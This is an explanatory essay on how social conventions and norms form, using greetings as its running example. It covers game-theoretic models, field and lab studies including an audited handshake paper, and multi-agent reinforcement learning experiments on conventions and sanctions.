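Suppose a town could settle on either hugging or nodding. If one person tries to hug and the other nods, only the one who nods gets anything out of the meeting. Ana's points are again listed first.

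| | Tom hugs | Tom nods |
|---|---|---|
| Ana hugs | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Ana nods | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both people to hug, and also for both to nod. Hugging is *payoff-dominant*, meaning that everyone earns more if they all hug than if they all nod. But Ana's best choice depends on *p*, the share of people who hug. A hug earns her 4*p*, and a nod earns her 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − *p*. Hugging is better for her only if 4*p* is more than 3 − *p*, which requires more than 60% of people to hug.

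If Ana has no idea what Tom will do and considers a hug and a nod equally likely, hugging earns her 2 points on average and nodding earns her 2.5. This makes nodding *risk-dominant*. Under the general definition for two players, which Bokrantz (2010) gives in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would take by being the only one to depart from it. Either person would lose 4 − 2 = 2 points by departing from a mutual hug and 3 − 0 = 3 by departing from a mutual nod, so the product is 4 for hugging and 9 for nodding.

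A nod is safer because most of its value doesn't depend on the other person. It is worth 2 points whatever Tom does and 1 more if he nods back, whereas a hug is worth 4 points if he returns it and nothing otherwise. Young gives an example with the same structure, in which people choose between two commodities that can serve as money or jewellery. A commodity is useful as money only if others accept it too, but its owner can wear it either way. If *a* is now its value as shared money and *b* its value as jewellery, the commodity with the higher *a* + *b* is better for everyone, but the one with the higher *a* + 2*b* is risk-dominant. The jewellery value counts double because, if others are equally likely to choose either commodity, the money is useful only half the time. By this formula, the hug scores 4 and the nod scores 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

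### How rare mistakes favour the safer convention

People do not have to think about risk for the safer convention to win. In Young's model of *adaptive play*, each person about to meet someone does the following, as Bokrantz describes it:

1. They look at a random sample of recent encounters.
2. They choose the best reply to what people did in that sample.
3. Occasionally they do something else by mistake.

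A "mistake" here is a departure from the best reply. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, lists inattention, experimentation and odd beliefs among the possible reasons for one.

If nobody ever makes a mistake, the group settles on a convention and keeps it, and early encounters determine which one. For this to happen, people must consult samples of past encounters that leave enough out, since different samples can lead them to different conclusions. Imagine two people at a narrow door, where one should go first and the other should wait. If both consult the same complete record, in which both people always pushed forward or both always waited, they will draw the same conclusion and fail to coordinate again, possibly forever.

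When people sometimes make mistakes, no convention is permanent, but some are easier to leave than others. Take the town where shaking hands has a payoff of 2 and bumping elbows has a payoff of 1, and suppose that people look at samples of ten. If everyone shakes hands, bumping becomes the better reply only when more than two thirds of a sample are elbow bumps, which means at least seven. If everyone bumps elbows, four handshakes are enough to make shaking the better reply. Once there are that many mistakes in recent memory, other people can happen to sample them and switch without making a mistake themselves. Later samples then include their choices, and the change can spread.

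If people make a mistake in one encounter out of a hundred, the chance that four given encounters all go wrong is one in 100 million, and for seven it is one in 100 trillion. Switching from elbows to handshakes is therefore very roughly a million times more likely than switching back, and over a long enough period the town spends nearly all its time shaking hands. This imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer. A convention is called *stochastically stable* if its share of the time does not shrink to zero as the error rate approaches zero.

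The stable convention in that town also has the highest payoff, but this isn't true in the town that can hug or nod. There, nodding is the better reply if a sample of ten contains at least five nods, while hugging is better only if it contains at least seven hugs. Four nods and six hugs produce a tie. The town will therefore mostly nod in the long run, even though everyone would be better off if they all hugged.

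This result is sensitive to details. Bokrantz notes that it does not extend to games with more players or options, and describes a variation by Sjaak Hurkens in which people may sample the same encounter more than once. In that version, a single mistake can fill much of a sample and tip the group in either direction, so both conventions remain possible in the long run. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability*, Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996 that an analyst can make any stable outcome win by choosing suitable error rates. The prediction that people end up with the safer convention therefore depends on the assumption that mistakes are about equally common under each convention.

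The outcome also depends on whether people can use both conventions. Goyal and Janssen (1997), in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, study communities with different conventions that come into contact. People can give up some payoff to stay flexible, like someone who is ready to hug huggers and nod at nodders. If interaction is local and people give up only a little, the payoff-dominant convention prevails in both communities. If they must give up a lot, the risk-dominant one does. This seems sensible, because a hug is risky only for someone who can't switch to a nod in time.

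### Crop shares in India and Illinois

Contracts between landowners and tenant farmers provide some of the best evidence on how real groups choose conventions. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) applies Young's theory to sharecropping. In Anagnou and Salge's account of the Indian villages he discusses, each village keeps to its own terms. We would expect this pattern if each village had its own history of chance events and little contact with the others.

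*Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) reports a similar pattern in 935 crop-sharing contracts from commercial farms in Illinois, surveyed in 1995. The parties could have agreed on any percentage, but the shares were nearly always simple fractions. In the north of the state, 95% of the contracts gave the tenant half the crop. In the south, 54% gave the tenant two thirds, 31% gave three fifths and 14% gave half.

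Soil quality explains part of this. Land in the south is poorer on average, so a tenant there needs a larger share to earn as much. But soil also varies widely within each region. In one northern county, the best farms were nearly twice as productive as the worst, and almost all of them still split the crop evenly. Farms with equally good soil often used different shares in different regions. Local wages don't explain the difference, because they were lower in the south, where tenants got more of the crop.

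Young and Burke's explanation combines focal points with custom. Simple fractions spare the parties a long and unpleasant negotiation, and each landlord and tenant are drawn to the fraction that their neighbours use. In the version of their model that Young presents, the appeal of a contract that gives the tenant a share *x* is

(1 − *x*)*s* + γ*n*,

where *s* is the expected output of the farm, *n* is the number of neighbouring farms that use the same contract, and γ measures the pull of custom. Suppose a farm's expected output is 100 and its four neighbours all split the crop evenly. Cutting the tenant's share from a half to two fifths would gain the landlord 10, if the tenant still accepted. Keeping the customary share is worth 4γ, so the landlord will keep it if γ is above 2.5.

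Young and Burke did not have the data to estimate γ, and neighbouring farms might share something else that the survey missed. Still, a hidden economic factor would be unlikely to produce exactly one half in one region and exactly two thirds in another. Payoffs seem to have influenced which fraction each region settled on, but only among the few fractions that were already focal.

The long-run prediction fits the Indian villages less well than the idea that history matters, because similar villages settled on different terms. If mistakes were very rare and enough time had passed, nearly all of them should have reached the same, most stable terms. Either several sets of terms were about equally stable, or not enough time had passed.

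### Is the long run too long?

*Coalitional stochastic stability* recounts the economist Glenn Ellison's 1993 objection that random errors may take an extremely long time to move a group from one convention to another. Even the easier switch between elbows and handshakes required four mistakes in a sample of ten. If people responded to the whole town's behavior instead of a small sample, over a third of the town would have to make the same mistake at about the same time. The payoffs would probably change long before that happened. Young acknowledges that models of this kind do not directly address how quickly people converge on a norm in practice.

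One reply, which Ellison himself made in 2000 and Naidu and Bowles made in 2005, is that a switch can be much faster if the group gets there in small steps. Suppose that everyone in a row of houses bumps elbows and greets only the two people next door, and that shaking again has a payoff of 2 and bumping a payoff of 1. Two neighbours then shake hands by mistake. Half of each one's partners now shake, which is above the threshold of one third, so they both continue. The people on either side of them also have one partner out of two who shakes, so they switch as well, and the handshake spreads along the whole row, however long it is. Two elbow bumpers in a row of handshakers would soon go back to shaking, because one half is below the threshold of two thirds for bumping.

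This also helps explain why clusters of players in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment kept using different names for the same face. Players earned the same amount for matching on any name, so the threshold was one half, and players on the border between two clusters had little reason to prefer one name over the other.

In *A Myopic (and Sometimes Blind) Eye on the Main Chance*, a review of Young's 1998 book on the theory, Shalizi explains that who meets whom hardly affects which conventions are stable, as long as people sometimes deal with others far away. It does affect how long each convention lasts and how quickly one replaces another. So the objection is strong for large groups in which everyone responds to everyone else, but much weaker for people who mostly respond to a few neighbours.

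### When people want different conventions

In the cases so far, everyone has agreed on which convention would be best. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, considers who controls the property in a marriage, a question on which men and women may disagree. Each partner proposes an arrangement, and if the proposals don't match, both get nothing.

| Arrangement | Man's payoff | Woman's payoff |
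|---|---|---|
| The man owns everything | 5 | 1 |
| They own it jointly | 3 | 3 |
| The woman owns everything | 1 | 5 |

None of these arrangements is better for both sexes, but some are more stable than others. If men own everything, a woman gets 1 by going along with it and could get 5 by owning everything herself, so she should hold out for full ownership once more than 1/(1 + 5), or one sixth, of men would accept it. Two such men in a sample of ten are enough. Under joint ownership, someone who holds out for full ownership gives up 3 for a chance at 5, and should do so only if more than three eighths of potential partners would agree, which means at least four in a sample of ten. An extreme arrangement leaves one side so dissatisfied that they will try something else after seeing a few exceptions. Joint ownership lasts because it takes more exceptions to displace it.

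How much people know about past encounters also affects which convention wins. Young describes an experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which groups of six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units, which cannot be divided evenly into halves or thirds. The buyers learned about the seller's recent demands through a network. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers settled on the same demand, after 33 rounds on average. Buyers who each had four contacts demanded about 10% more than buyers in a star-shaped network, where five of the six had only one contact. This fits the theory, since a person who sees only a couple of past encounters may lower their demands after one or two bad reports.

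A prediction of compromise can be consistent with the grossly unequal terms of many customary contracts between landlords and tenants, or employers and workers. Shalizi points out that the theory only concerns what each side gains compared with having no agreement. Without one, a landlord might have to leave a field fallow, while a labourer might starve. A contract that barely keeps the labourer alive could then count as a large gain for both.

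### Learning agents with different tastes

The people in Young's models know their own payoffs and work out a best reply. Köster and colleagues asked whether agents that start with no knowledge of the game could form a convention out of habit. They used *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own reward.

The 24 agents moved around a grid with 685 berry plants, divided equally among five colours at the start of each episode. An agent earned 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. It could also recolour unripe berries, or zap another agent to remove it from the game temporarily. Berries ripened much faster when more plants were the same colour, so all the agents could eat far more if every plant were one colour, but they had different favourites. Recolouring also took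 time that an agent could have spent eating.

In the main experiment, eleven agents preferred red, groups of five, four and four preferred three other colours, and none preferred the fifth. At first, each group planted its own favourite. As training went on, the blue group started planting red, and later the yellow group did too. Adopting a convention against their own taste made sense because a red berry was worth half as much to them as a favourite one, so they were better off with red once it let them eat more than twice as many berries. Runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

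The convention was never complete. Agents generally stopped adding to the leading colour once it covered about 58% of the plants, even when all 24 had the same favourite. Beyond that point, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. If all agents had pursued their own taste with equal success, red would have covered 11/24, or 46%, so the change in the groups' planting is clearer evidence of a convention than the final mix of colours.

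Several things affected which colour won:

- **Group size.** With four groups of six, the agents kept replanting one another's berries, zapped each other more and ate less. In shorter runs, a colour took off only when most agents preferred it, and not always then.
- **Strength of preference.** A group of eight could pull the colours its way against a group of sixteen if its members got a high enough reward for their favourite. Köster and colleagues had also expected a few especially keen members to help a group get started, but groups whose members all cared equally did better.
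- **Brightness.** With four equal groups, making one colour brighter than the others was enough to make it win.

The brightness result resembles a focal point, but it arose because bright colours have a larger effect on the kind of neural network that processed what the agents saw. The agents were not guessing what others would notice, whereas Schelling's students presumably were.

The starting colour could matter more than the agents' preferences. When every plant was yellow at the start, agents with four different favourite colours learned to leave them yellow. Even when all 24 agents preferred red, they made no strong effort to replace the yellow plants. A red field would have earned them twice as much per berry, but an agent that started planting red on its own would have got a few slow-ripening red berries and a smaller yellow harvest.

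## What do greetings and other social signals contribute?

Most of the models so far leave out what happens just before people choose. In real life, Tom can see Ana's arm start to move, the look on her face and the club scarf she has put on. Each of these can be a *signal*, an observable act from which others infer something they can't see. Tom can use a greeting to infer what Ana is about to do, what kind of partner she is likely to be, or which group she belongs to.

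### What I am about to do

David Lewis's work on convention also includes a simple model of how signals get their meaning. One player knows something that the other has to act on. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want a handshake or an elbow bump. Just before greeting Tom, she either moves her arm forward or bends it. Tom sees the movement but doesn't know which greeting she wants, and then offers a hand or an elbow. Each gets 1 point if he picks the greeting she wants and 0 if he doesn't. The table gives their average payoff for some of the rules they might follow.

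| | Tom reads "forward" as a handshake and "bent" as a bump | Tom reads them the other way round | Tom always offers a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana moves her arm forward for a handshake and bends it for a bump | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Ana does the reverse | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Ana always moves her arm forward | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Lewis called the two combinations that always succeed *signalling systems*. Both are equilibria and neither is better than the other, so the meaning of a signal is a convention. In the bottom right-hand corner, Ana's arm gives Tom no information and he ignores it. This is also an equilibrium, because neither of them can do better by changing alone. It is called a *pooling equilibrium*.

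Groups don't usually get stuck there if both intentions are equally common. In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms explains that every equilibrium except the signalling systems is then unstable. The argument fails when one intention is much more common. If Ana wants a handshake nine times out of ten, Tom matches her that often by always offering a hand. As long as her movements carry no information, answering a bent arm with an elbow would make him wrong nine times out of ten. So he has a reason to ignore her arm, and she then has no reason to use it as a signal. Signals of intention are therefore hardest to establish where nearly everyone wants the same greeting, though people also need them least in those groups.

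An outstretched hand is easier to read than most signals because it is the start of a handshake. Once Tom sees it, he no longer has to estimate how many people in town shake hands. He can take the hand and get 1 point, or lift an elbow and get 0. The signal fails if both people start different greetings at the same moment, or if one of them is unwilling to touch the other, as many people were in 2020.

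A readable signal helps Ana and Tom more than it helps the town, because it prevents the mismatches that push people towards a shared convention. Katoh and colleagues' reward-learning agents never settled on a common opening, because their partners copied whichever one they saw.

### The secret handshake

Signals can also get a group out of a bad convention. In the town where people can hug or nod, everyone gets a payoff of 4 if they all hug and 3 if they all nod, but a person does better by hugging than by nodding only when more than 60% of people hug.

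Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, found a way around this threshold. Suppose a few newcomers make a small sign, such as a tug at the ear, before each greeting. They hug anyone who makes the same sign and nod at everyone else. A newcomer who meets a resident nods and earns 3, as residents do with each other. Two newcomers hug and earn 4 each. If a share *m* of the town makes the sign, newcomers earn 3 + *m* on average and residents earn 3. Newcomers do better however few they are, so hugging takes over if people copy whoever does best. Robson's argument covers any game with several stable strategies that have different payoffs, and newcomers can displace any strategy with a lower payoff than another.

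Copying the sign does no harm in this town, because anyone who tugs an ear does better by following through with a hug. Someone who tugs an ear and then nods at a hugger gets 2 instead of 4.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain by faking a signal of cooperation. Say that two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. In a population of defectors, people who cooperate only with those who know a secret handshake earn 3 from each other and 2 from everyone else, so they spread. But someone who learns the handshake and then defects earns 5 from each of them. These impostors spread until the handshake is worthless and everyone defects again. Robson concluded that cooperation could arise for a while but not last, at least when partners play only once.

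Once impostors have learned a group's handshake, a new group can invent a different one, and the cycle starts again. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied this cycle in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. They found that as new strategies become rarer, the share of time that the population spends cooperating approaches one half. The later journal version, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, claims only that this share is a positive fraction. Their simulations with more frequent mutations sometimes produced long periods of cooperation, usually when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and cheating a cooperator brought little extra.

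### Patience as a signal

A signal may be harder to fake, and so more reliable, if sending it takes money or effort. The legal scholar Eric Posner built a theory of norms on this idea in *Law and Social Norms* (2000). Someone who deals repeatedly with the same partner can cheat now or keep the relationship for its later benefits, and patient people have more reason to keep it. Everyone therefore wants patient partners and wants to look patient. Posner argues that people give gifts, mind their manners and follow fashions largely to look patient.

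*Signaling Discount Rates* (McAdams, 2000), a review of Posner's book, discusses his example of a gift. A future relationship is worth 10. A patient person discounts this by 10% and values it at 9 today, while an impatient person discounts it by 30% and values it at 7. Only the patient person would gain from giving a gift that costs 8, so giving it shows that the giver is patient. If shops sell gifts only at 5 or 10, nobody will pay 10, but both types would pay 5. Either everyone gives the cheaper gift or nobody gives anything, and in both cases people can't tell who is patient.

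A handshake takes almost no effort, so it resembles the cheaper gift. Impatient people can shake hands as easily as patient ones. On Posner's theory, they do so because refusing would make them look bad. People should therefore learn more from a refusal than from a handshake.

The theory fits almost anything. Any visible, costly act could signal patience, and Posner's examples in an interview with the University of Chicago Chronicle included clothes, a nice car and gifts to charity. McAdams objects that the theory relies on "norm entrepreneurs" to create new norms without explaining or limiting how they do it, which makes the theory hard to test. He also finds some of its implications improbable, such as that old people and members of small, stable groups should comply with norms less than others do. *Norms and Signals*, another essay on the book, raises doubts that costly signalling solves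 social dilemmas as often as Posner believes. Posner later wrote, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, that game-theoretic models of norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". The gift example still shows how a costly signal can work, but it doesn't show that most norms are signals of this kind or explain why people shake hands rather than bow.

### Does a handshake make people cooperate?

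*Handshaking Promotes Deal-Making by Signaling Cooperative Intent* (Schroeder, Risen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a handshake changes how people treat each other in negotiations and games. Its results need care because one of its four authors is Francesca Gino. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers (Washington Examiner, *Harvard revokes tenure from professor for first time in eight decades*). Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026, a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard, but he emphasised that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked him to reconsider one of the claims (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider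 Ruling*).

Gino's three co-authors audited the handshake paper and summarised the results in *Living #31* on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind all of Gino's joint papers. They state that Gino supplied only Study 6. They never had its raw data, though they saw no obvious problem in the cleaned data she sent them. They could not find the raw data for four of the other studies, which were more than six years old. The site posts what authors submit without vetting it, so no outsider has confirmed these answers.

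The table covers every main study except Study 3. An effect size of 1 means the groups differed by one standard deviation. The effect sizes for Studies 2 and 4 are estimates from the published averages.

| Study | Who took part | With a handshake | Without | Effect size | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 103 pairs of business students, who chose whether to shake | Joint score 0.13 above average (in standard deviations) | 0.33 below | 0.45 | Missing |
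| 1b | 35 pairs on video, who chose whether to shake | 1,288 joint points | 1,275.5 | 0.74 | Missing |
| 2 | 60 pairs, assigned at random | 84.2 joint points out of 88 | 82.0 | about 0.7 | Missing |
| 4 | 120 pairs in a six-round game, assigned at random | 51% defected at least once | 68% | about 0.3 | Missing |
| 5 | 201 people online, who read that their partner had accepted or avoided someone's handshake | 21% chose to defect | 49% | 0.62 | Available |
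| 6 | 85 pairs of executives, assigned at random | Buyer got 57% of the amount at stake | 78% | 1.04 | Only Gino's cleaned file |

Studies 1a and 1b can't show that handshakes caused anything, because friendlier pairs may simply shake hands more often. Study 2 is better evidence that handshakes have an effect. Pairs who shook hands told each other more openly what they cared about, which let them find trades that suited both. Study 6 has the largest effect in the table, but its data came from Gino and nobody else can check the data against the original records, so it seems best to leave it out.

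In Study 3, people rated how cooperative they expected a future negotiating partner to be, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.8 when they had read that the partner accepted a handshake, 2.4 when the partner had avoided one, and 3.6 when they had no information about a handshake. The audit found that one person had probably answered the survey 34 times. Removing those answers significantly changed the result for people's own willingness to cooperate, but not the results for the partner's expected cooperation or warmth. The co-authors then repeated the study with 901 people, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found all the effects they had predicted. The journal has published a correction.

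The ratings of warmth fit the idea that a refusal is more informative than a handshake. Compared with no information, a handshake raised the ratings by about half a point, while a refusal lowered them by one and a half points. But the two effects on expected cooperation were about equally large.

Study 5 also shows that the signal's effect depends on what people think lies behind it. Another 204 participants read that the partner had mentioned feeling sick and perhaps being contagious. The handshake then made almost no difference, with 29% defecting against a partner who had shaken hands and 31% against one who had not. Its effect on people's choices disappeared rather than reversed, although the paper's abstract describes the handshake as reducing cooperation in this case.

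The effect of shaking hands in Study 4 may also have depended on how players were paid. Half the pairs earned a bonus based on their combined points, so cooperating raised the bonus whatever the partner did, and the players' interests no longer conflicted. In these pairs, 35% of players who had shaken hands defected at least once, compared with 65% of the others. The remaining pairs earned a bonus for beating their partner, and the figures were about 67% and 70%. The difference between the two halves could be chance, but the secret-handshake models would predict it, because a friendly gesture is believable when the person making it has nothing to gain by lying.

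The experiment closest to an ordinary greeting took place in a science museum, where Schroeder and colleagues told each member of 73 pairs of strangers whether to shake hands. People formed the worst impressions of each other when one held out a hand and the other avoided it. They got on better when neither tried to shake hands. Their ratings did not differ by whether they had offered the hand or avoided it, as one would expect in a coordination game, where a mismatch leaves both players worse off.

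The best-supported finding is that people see a handshake as a sign of cooperation and refusing one as a sign of the opposite. The evidence that the handshake itself leads to better deals is weaker because it comes from studies whose raw data are missing.

### Which group I belong to

People can use a stranger's accent, clothes or hairstyle to judge which conventions to expect. *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003) models how such arbitrary markers come to predict behaviour. Each person has one of two behaviours and one of two visible markers. Two people do better if their behaviours match. They can't see each other's behaviour in advance, but they can see markers, and they tend to deal with people who share their own. People also copy those who do well, and some move between groups.

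In one hypothetical town, 90% of people shake hands and 90% wear red hats, but the two are independent, so knowing someone's hat color doesn't help predict their greeting. In a second town, 90% bump elbows and 90% wear blue hats, again independently. In the first town, 81% of people therefore shake hands and wear red (0.9 × 0.9), while 1% bump elbows and wear blue. The second town has these percentages reversed. If the two populations mix completely, 82% of people will either shake hands and wear red or bump elbows and wear blue. Hat color is then a good guide to greetings, although nobody intended it to be.

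People can now benefit from choosing partners by their hats. Two people picked at random have a 50% chance of using the same greeting. For two people in red hats, the chance is 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%. People with the common combinations of hat and greeting do better, so others copy them, and the link between hat and greeting gets stronger. In one simulation, the two groups began with a slight difference in behaviour (55% against 45%), and the same marker was more common in both. They ended up with different behaviours and different markers.

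Once this has happened, contact between groups no longer has to produce a single convention, as it does when two towns merge in the naming game. A person in a blue hat mostly meets other people in blue hats, so has few mismatches. In the extreme case, where people deal only with those who share their marker and always copy marker and behaviour together, the two groups can keep separate conventions even while living completely intermingled.

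The link between hat and greeting disappears if people often copy one from one person and the other from someone else. If too many people move between groups, one behaviour takes over everywhere. McElreath and colleagues found no case in which groups kept different markers but ended up with the same behaviour. With ten groups arranged in a ring, markers predicted behaviour best at the borders between regions and hardly at all in the middle of a region, where almost everyone behaved the same. Researchers can look for this pattern outside the model.

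An older theory holds that group markers exist so that people can direct help to their own group. McElreath and colleagues reject it because a selfish person can wear the marker and take the help without giving any. Impostors in the prisoner's dilemma exploit the secret handshake in the same way. A marker of conventions is harder to exploit, because someone who wears a red hat but bumps elbows only ends up with more mismatches.

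### When everyone seems to approve

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called it *preference falsification* when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. If many people do this at once, they can produce *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group privately reject something but wrongly believe most others accept it.

Suppose that only 30% of a town likes hugging, but everyone hugs with a smile so as not to seem cold. This is a pooling equilibrium like the one in Lewis's game, because people who like hugs and people who don't send the same signal. A hug therefore says nothing about whether someone enjoys it, and the chance that they do is still 30%. But suppose Ana believes that people who dislike hugs would smile and hug only one time in ten. Even if she started with the correct figure of 30%, she would conclude from a single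 hug that the other person enjoys it with a probability of

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 81%.

Ana knows she is pretending but mistakenly assumes that others are not. Everyone who watches her then has one more reason to make the same mistake.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented this kind of error in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). Students at Princeton University believed that the average student was more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they were. That can't be true of most students if they reported their own feelings honestly, although some may have played down their comfort in the survey. In Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) that most of the young married men they surveyed supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other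 men did. When the researchers told them the true figure, more of them signed their wives up for a job-matching service, so some had apparently held back because they misjudged their neighbours' opinions.

People can follow a convention they dislike without pretending to like it. Someone who would prefer to bow may shake hands because the other person will, and would say so if asked. Hiding the dislike is harmful because nobody then learns that a change would be welcome. People can add to the deception by punishing others in order to look sincere.

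### Faster agreement or separate camps?

People can form conventions without any of these signals, as the freely mixing players in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment did. How much a signal helps depends partly on how much people lose when they fail to coordinate. Hawkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of players repeatedly moved towards two targets, one of which paid more. If both went for the same target, neither earned anything. A pair could avoid this with a convention, such as taking turns at the better target. Some pairs could change direction as they watched each other move, while others had to choose a target in advance.

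When the targets paid 1 and 2 cents, players who could see each other mostly adjusted to one another as they went and needed a convention less. When the targets paid 1 and 4 cents, they formed more stable conventions than players who couldn't see each other. Visible intentions can therefore replace a convention when the stakes are low and help players form one when the stakes are higher.

Change happens faster when a sign lets people who want a better convention find each other, because they can start using that convention among themselves without waiting for a majority. Group markers slow change across the population as a whole, because they help people agree within each group and so remove much of the pressure for the groups to agree with each other.

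The friendly meaning of a handshake makes it harder to replace, even with a greeting that would work equally well. Suppose that matching on either greeting is worth 1 point and a mismatch is worth nothing. Ana should then switch to elbows once more than half of her partners have done so. Now suppose that people who hold out a hand take a lifted elbow as a refusal, so Ana loses a point whenever she offers them one. If a share *q* of her partners use elbows, she earns *q* − (1 − *q*) on average by offering an elbow and 1 − *q* by offering a hand. The elbow is better only if *q* is above two thirds.

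## How do approval and punishment turn conventions into norms?

A convention becomes a norm as well once people hold what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, so that Ana offers her hand partly because others think she should. A group can also use approval and disapproval to sustain behaviour that goes against each member's own interest and that nobody would keep up otherwise.

### A penalty that changes the game

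Suppose that Ana and Tom share a staircase, and each can sweep it or leave it to the other. Each gets 3 if both sweep and 2 if neither does. If only one sweeps, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Tom does, Ana gets 2 more by not sweeping. The same is true for Tom, so neither sweeps.

Now suppose that the neighbours scold anyone who doesn't sweep, and that a scolding is as bad as losing 3 points.

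| | Tom sweeps | Tom does not sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sweeps | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Ana does not sweep | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Ana now does better by sweeping whatever Tom does, since 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1. Both sweeping is an equilibrium. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect, because a person would otherwise gain 2 by not sweeping.

Some neighbours may not bother to scold. If a single neighbour passes by and a share *r* of them would scold, the average penalty for not sweeping is 3*r*, so Ana should sweep only if *r* is above two thirds. As with a greeting, her best choice depends on what she expects other people to do, but here she has to predict how the neighbours would react if she didn't sweep.

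### Who pays to punish?

Scolding is unpleasant for the person who does it, so suppose the scolder loses 1 point. A neighbour who sweeps but never scolds has the same clean staircase as the others and keeps that point. If people copy whoever does best, they will stop scolding, and then they will stop sweeping.

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed punishing people who fail to punish as a solution. He called such a norm a *metanorm*. If a neighbour who lets an offence pass is also scolded, and loses 3 points as a result, she loses less by giving up 1 point to scold the offender. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses the term more broadly for any informal rule about how to enforce norms, and notes that these rules vary substantially between societies.

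One rule can cover every level of enforcement if it tells people to punish anyone who breaks it, including by failing to punish. No separate rule is then needed for those who spare the non-punishers. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied such "moralistic" strategies in 1992 and found that one can be stable once it is common, provided that punishment is severe enough. Enforcement also takes little effort by then, because hardly anyone breaks the rule.

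Boyd and Richerson argue in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* that punishment can sustain a rule even if the rule is useless. Suppose that the neighbours must hop three times before entering the building. Each of them loses 1 point by hopping, and nobody benefits. If they lose 3 points for failing to hop, and 3 for failing to scold someone who didn't hop, everyone will hop.

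This explains how a norm can last once it is common, but not how it becomes common. In a building where nobody sweeps, the first person to scold would have to scold everyone. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) mentions several ways punishment might have started. People might have a slight tendency to punish whatever others punish. They might first signal that they are willing to punish, and do so only if enough others signal the same. Or punishment by outsiders might have developed from helping victims retaliate.

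People may also punish without weighing the costs. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, much enforcement is probably very simple. People like the familiar and find unexpected events unpleasant, so they are friendlier to someone who does the usual thing. In studies that used unrelated videos to change people's moods, happy people punished less than angry ones, which fits this idea. If this is right, someone who offers an elbow in a town of handshakers may get cold looks from people who gain nothing by giving them.

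### Agents that learn what their group punishes

Boyd and Richerson took the rule as given. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tested whether learning agents could develop a rule of their own. The agents learned by trial and error, each from its own rewards, with three additions:

1. All sanctions are public. Whenever one agent has the chance to punish another, every agent learns what the situation looked like and whether the punishment happened. Passing up the chance counts as approval.
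2. Each agent uses this record to train a *classifier*, a neural network that sorts what it sees into conduct the group would punish and conduct it would not.
3. An agent gets a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would disapprove. It pays a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for punishing when the classifier predicts approval.

The agents never see one another's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this setup to a road where human drivers and self-driving cars honk at bad driving and a shared database records every honk.

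The bonus serves the same purpose as a metanorm. Each agent has a built-in motive to punish as its group does, even though nobody punishes it for being lenient. The experiment therefore shows what effects such a motive can have, but doesn't explain where the motive comes from.

Vinitsky and colleagues used two environments. The first was a smaller version of the berry field that Köster, McKee and colleagues had used, where berries of a colour grow faster the more common that colour is. Eight of the 16 agents preferred red, eight preferred green, and none preferred the third colour, blue. Agents again earned 2 points for a berry of their preferred colour and 1 for any other. In the second environment, apples grew well only if the agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both environments, the agents had to settle on one option, and each had an incentive to eat while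 others did the planting or cleaning. Sanctions could help with both problems by showing which option the group had settled on and by penalising agents that left the work to others.

The agents could punish with a beam that froze its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from the target and removed it from the game for another 25 steps. An agent's colour showed which berry it had last planted or which pollution it had last cleaned. Agents that had recently only been eating tended to turn grey, which made idlers easy to spot.

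The researchers compared these groups with groups that used the same learning method without the classifier or bonus. They did 20 runs in the berry field and 10 in the apple environment. With the classifier and bonus, the leading colour in the berry field came to cover more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. In the apple environment, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry field and rose in the apple environment, so the gain must have come from how the agents used the beam rather than from less punishment. In the berry field, idling or planting a rival colour became more likely to draw a hit than planting the leading colour.

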